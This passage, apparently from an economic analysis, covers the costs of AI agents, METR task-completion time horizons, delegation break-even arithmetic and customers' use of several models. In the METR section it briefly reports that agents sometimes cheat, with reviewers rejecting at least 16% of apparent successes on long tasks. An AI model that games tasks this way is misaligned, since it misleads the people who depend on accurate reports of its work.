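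These costs make a flat subscription risky for the supplier. At these prices, someone who asks ten questions a day uses $5.25 worth of service a month, so a $20 subscription is profitable, but someone who runs an agent for an hour on each of 20 working days uses $119 worth. The supplier has to limit use, raise the subscription price or charge by the token. Anthropic expects usage-based charges to bring in "the substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Reuters.

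In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. Its operating loss was $693 million, compared with $8.1 billion for all of 2025, so revenue was growing much faster than costs. But the company has promised to buy computing for years ahead, and must pay for much of it whether or not it has customers for it. Muppidi and Hirsch put the contracts at up to $807 billion and note that many customers can reduce their spending at any time.

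Heavy use costs far more than the example suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At $6 an hour, $2,400 pays for 400 hours of agent work, which is possible in a day only because one person can run many agents at once. OpenAI's researchers don't pay these bills, so the figures don't show what an outside customer would spend. But when the researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing.

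### How long a task an agent can complete

Customers can only delegate a job if the agent has a reasonable chance of finishing it. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
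2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

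*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September implies a similar rate, with a doubling about every four months, though METR changed its set of tasks in between. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

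A 50% chance of success is too low for many purposes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) quotes METR's estimates of the task lengths that public models could handle in early 2026: about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1.5 hours at 80%. The odds of success therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1 as task length doubles three times. If each doubling reduces the odds by the same factor, about 1.6, the agent would succeed on 61% of six-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks. On the same curve, 99% reliability is limited to tasks of less than a minute, although METR has too few short tasks to measure that accurately.

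METR's tasks are also easier to delegate than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and results that software can grade. The human completion times come from people who were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, so an experienced employee might finish sooner. Agents also sometimes cheat. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

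Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours, compared with METR's estimate of a working week. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI's figures are probably a better guide than METR's to what customers can expect from messy work, but AI research is harder than most of what customers delegate.

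Agents can be worth buying even if they often fail, as long as checking their work is cheap. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and a task takes three hours, so doing it by hand costs $300. An agent's attempt costs $20 and the engineer needs half an hour to check it, for a total of $70. If a failed attempt is worthless, delegation saves money when the agent succeeds more than 70/300, or 23%, of the time. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of about this length was 23% in March and 46% in October. On these assumptions, delegation would have roughly broken even in March and saved an average of $68 per task in October.

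If checking takes an hour and a half instead, the threshold rises to 57% and delegation still isn't worthwhile. This helps explain why agents succeeded first in programming, where automatic tests do much of the checking. A legal argument or a business plan has no such test, and an expert may need nearly as long to check it as to write it.

### One model or several

Usage figures give mixed evidence of demand for breadth. Individuals' use of Claude on Claude.ai became more varied, while businesses' use through the API became more concentrated. Anthropic reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, partly because programming was moving elsewhere and partly because new users asked about sports, products and home repairs. On the API, the top ten tasks rose from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026.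 Mostly programming-related tasks made up 46% of API traffic in November and 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February.

People also choose different models for different tasks. Among paying users of Claude.ai, Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, handled 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on the website and 2.8 points in the API for each extra $10 in the hourly wage for a type of work. Developers may be more responsive because they pay by the token and can automatically send each kind of request to a different model. This is evidence that customers want several models, though the ones compared here are general models at different prices rather than specialists in different subjects.

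Market shares don't show whether a typical company buys from one lab or several. If four labs each have a quarter of the market, every customer might buy from just one lab or split its spending equally among all four. Cloud services make it easy for companies that buy Claude through them to use other suppliers too. According to Reuters, 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, which are also its direct rivals in AI. A company that buys Claude from Google can also get Gemini there, but the sales figures don't show how many do.

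Some customers use a general agent to replace specialised software. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that of 100 internal tools the interviewees had built with AI and described in detail, 20 replaced software bought from a vendor, and the other 80 automated work that people had done by hand. The sample isn't representative and includes only Anthropic's own customers.

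Coding agents offer support for both general-purpose and narrow AI. One general agent can make a scheduling tool for a trucking firm and a document checker for a law firm, which is strong evidence of its breadth. But the program each company then uses every day is narrow and may not contain a language model. Drexler expected advanced AI to make new services on demand, which is a fair description of what a coding agent does.

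Spending on programming is much better evidence of demand for agents than of demand for general models. Customers pay by the token for long chains of actions, and most would presumably stop if the results weren't useful. But programming is only one field, and its volume is so large that a specialised model could easily pay for itself. Customers who wanted only programming could spend just as much on agents that knew little about medicine or law.

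The growth of Codex among non-developers, and of Claude Code for documents and data analysis, is better evidence of broad use. Both findings come from companies that benefit from reporting them, and neither shows how much money is involved. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation, because revenue growth fell from 147% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. If programmers already have most of the agents they want, further growth will have to come from other occupations, where checking the work takes longer.
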